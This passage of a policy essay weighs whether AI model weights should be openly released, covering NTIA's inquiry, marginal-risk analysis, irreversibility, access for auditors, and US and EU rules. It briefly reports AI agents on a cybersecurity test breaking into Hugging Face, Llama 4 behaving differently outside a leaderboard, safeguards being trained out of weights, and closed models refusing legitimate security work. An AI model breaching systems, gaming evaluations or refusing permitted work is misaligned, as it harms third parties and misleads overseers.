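| Foreign military use | Rival states save the cost of training a model | Nobody knew how much the models helped, and some hostile groups were using closed ones |

The third row is the hardest to reconcile with a rule based on model size. NTIA found the clearest documented harm in image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million weights. A ban on releasing models with tens of billions of weights would not have covered that model.

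### Why NTIA chose to watch

NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, writing that there wasn't enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A ban would also have prevented research that could supply better evidence. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for software. And if other countries didn't restrict their own developers, the risks would remain whatever the United States did.

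Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access to models or take other steps if a risk crossed its threshold. NTIA conceded that the government didn't yet have the staff or expertise to do this, and that proof of a model's danger might arrive only after its release, when nobody can take it back.

To address the second weakness, NTIA recommended audits of some closed models, with access for independent researchers as well as the government. Open models tend to acquire the abilities of the best closed ones some time later, so a dangerous ability found in a closed model is likely to appear in open ones after an interval that NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Structured access is usually presented as an alternative to open release, but here it would warn the government when open release was becoming dangerous.

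### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was the research paper that did most to spread this approach. It examined what harm open weights add to the harm people can already do with closed models, search engines and older software. Pineau, then still at Meta, was one of its 25 authors.

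"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse. An analyst should describe the threat and who would carry it out, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily defences could adapt, and the assumptions made. The paper applies these steps to seven studies, one for each kind of misuse, and finds six incomplete. It notes that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't by itself show that open models add risk. A lack of studies showing added risk doesn't prove that there is none.

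In their own analyses, they thought open models added little risk of automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this. They thought the added risk of fake sexual images of real people was considerable, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person.

The answer can depend on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker succeeds 5% of the time with a search engine, 6% with a closed model after getting round its filters, and 8% with a new open model. The new model adds three percentage points over the search engine and two over the closed model, but only half a point if someone else has already released an open model that gives 7.5%. NTIA used this last kind of comparison, which makes sense for a rule that can only affect future releases. But if ten developers in turn each added half a point, the attacker's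 chances would rise by five points without any single release looking important. NTIA partly recognised this, warning that existing unsafe models don't make it wise to release another. A limit on total risk would address the problem better than a limit on each addition.

Kapoor and colleagues also argued that weights help science. They cited interpretability and security research, as well as a study that simulated how people behave online, including how they insult one another. Its researchers needed a model without safety filters because most closed products would have suppressed the insults. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that weights are often not enough. For example, researchers need the training data to find out whether a model amplifies the biases in it.

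### Release can't be undone

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the main case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that openness had so far done more good than harm in most software and AI. But they worried about future models that could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and concluded that developers should not open-source some of these, "at least not initially".

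Much of their argument is about why models differ from ordinary software. A patch can usually fix a flaw in open-source software completely, and users install it because it protects them. A flaw in a model is harder to locate, and further training seldom removes it entirely. Safety updates also tend to remove abilities, so the people who most want those abilities have the least reason to install the updates. Anyone can also take the original weights and train the safeguards out for far less than it costs to build a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents.

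Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can recall released weights. They disagree with Seger and colleagues mostly about who has to show what before a release. Kapoor's group asks critics for evidence of added risk, while Seger's group wants developers to assess the risk first, including what a model could do after someone modifies it.

Because a release cannot be undone, even a small chance of harm justifies a delay when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model has a probability p of causing 100 units of harm and otherwise gives 5 units of research benefit. Waiting six months would reveal which it is but reduce the benefit to 4 units. Releasing now has an expected value of 5(1 − p) − 100p. Waiting has an expected value of 4(1 − p), because the developer then releases only if the model is safe. The two are equal when p is 1/101, so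 waiting is better if the chance of harm is above roughly 1%.

The calculation depends on people learning something during the delay. If nobody tests the model in those six months, waiting only slows research. The calculation therefore supports staged release with outside testing much more than it supports keeping a model closed for good. It also gives no reason to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

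Seger's group looked for safer ways to get each benefit of openness. For outside scrutiny, they suggested staged release, audits, downloads for vetted researchers only, and research services that let approved users retrain a model without holding a copy. They admitted that each had drawbacks. A vetted researcher can leak the weights, as had just happened with LLaMA. OpenAI's contest for finding ways around ChatGPT's safeguards drew more than 1,500 entries but apparently turned up few problems that its own testers had missed.

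### Who needs a copy of a dangerous model

A developer might report that its model refuses to guide a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen, even though the model is capable of it. Someone outside the company should check this claim. A good test includes retraining the model slightly to see whether it still refuses, so the checkers need the weights or a service that lets them adjust the weights. Several independent teams could do this on the developer's own machines.

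The verification argument gives those teams a strong claim to access, but I don't think it gives everyone else one. Ten competent teams that reach the same answer verify a result about as well as ten thousand would, and each further copy goes to someone who might use it for harm. Scientists already accept similar limits. They check studies of medical records by applying for access to the records, and few people think this makes the studies unscientific. Zhang, who wanted GPT-2 released on scientific grounds, would have made an exception for this model.

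Defenders of release reply that developers who control access to a model also choose who can scrutinize it. Several cases support this. Google alone decided who received AlphaFold 3's weights, and its terms excluded all companies. Meta gave no reasons when it refused applicants access to OPT-175B. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Seger's group also wrote that, without standard procedures, a lab could pick an "easy" or "friendly" auditor.

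This is a good reason to take the choice away from developers. Seger's group suggested independent selection of auditors, compulsory audits for the most dangerous models, and a body with varied membership to decide which researchers get access. Such a body could publish its criteria, explain refusals, hear appeals, and guarantee that checkers may publish without the developer's consent. A government could also run it badly or use it to keep out its own critics, but applicants could at least complain to someone other than the developer.

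Even a fair gatekeeper would miss some useful checkers, because nobody can predict who will find a mistake. A panel choosing experts in 2019 would hardly have picked two master's students who had never worked on language models. The testers who noticed that Llama 4 behaved differently outside LMArena were simply people who had downloaded it. No selection rule can remove this loss entirely. It is enough to favour public release for a model that adds little risk, but not for the pathogen model, though the developer could release those weights later, once defences have improved.

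### Washington and Brussels after the inquiry

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had mandated NTIA's inquiry. His administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, was close to the option NTIA had passed over, which was to promote openness. One reason it gave was that academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. It also argued that start-ups could use open models without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately, and that American open models could become the world's standard.

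The plan proposed more computing power for academics, but it left release decisions to developers and did not call for them to publish training data with their weights. It kept part of NTIA's approach by assigning the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate leading models for national security risks.

The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They need not prepare the technical documents that others must keep for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The reason given in the preamble is that releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data, as the RedPajama team found when it tried to rebuild LLaMA's training data. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably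 doesn't qualify as open, because it requires large companies to make a separate agreement.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", as Constantin pointed out when Meta was deciding what to do with Muse Spark 1.3. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act doesn't forbid publication, but publishing the weights makes it hard to report incidents, since they can happen on computers the developer can't monitor, and pointless to secure the model against theft, since anyone can download it.

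The European rule favours developers who publish weights, but it requires them to disclose much less than an outsider would need to trace a result back to its cause. Both the rule and the American plan treat downloadable weights as the main sign of openness, although most of the claims that outsiders have failed to check were about training.

### The gap in 2026

By August 2026 the American debate was mainly about competition. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) covered Zuckerberg's call for the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. It also reported that Chinese start-ups led the field and that models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the top American systems.

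NTIA had expected open models to match the leading closed ones within months or years. If the best Chinese models are as close as Reuters reported, the lag is now short. NTIA's own inquiry took nine months from executive order to report, so a government that started a similar process today, after seeing a dangerous skill in a public closed model, might well finish after an open model had caught up. With so little time, monitoring works only if officials decide in advance what they will do at each threshold. An American restriction also wouldn't bind Moonshot, so unless China agreed to something similar, it would mostly delay models that already trail the Chinese ones.

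The evidence on misuse has changed as well. Kapoor's group judged the added risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't upset the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The 2024 findings described much weaker systems, so they are not a sound basis for judging a model that can do this.

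The attackers ran on a closed model, which shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious harm. But OpenAI could stop its own agents and study their records. Once people can download a model that is equally good at hacking, no company will be able to switch off the copies.

Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack. According to Reuters, it said that closed models came with restrictions on cybersecurity work. This is the best recent example of access restrictions blocking someone with an urgent and legitimate need. A vetting scheme could have helped only if it had approved the company's security staff before the attack, since they could hardly have waited for approval during it.
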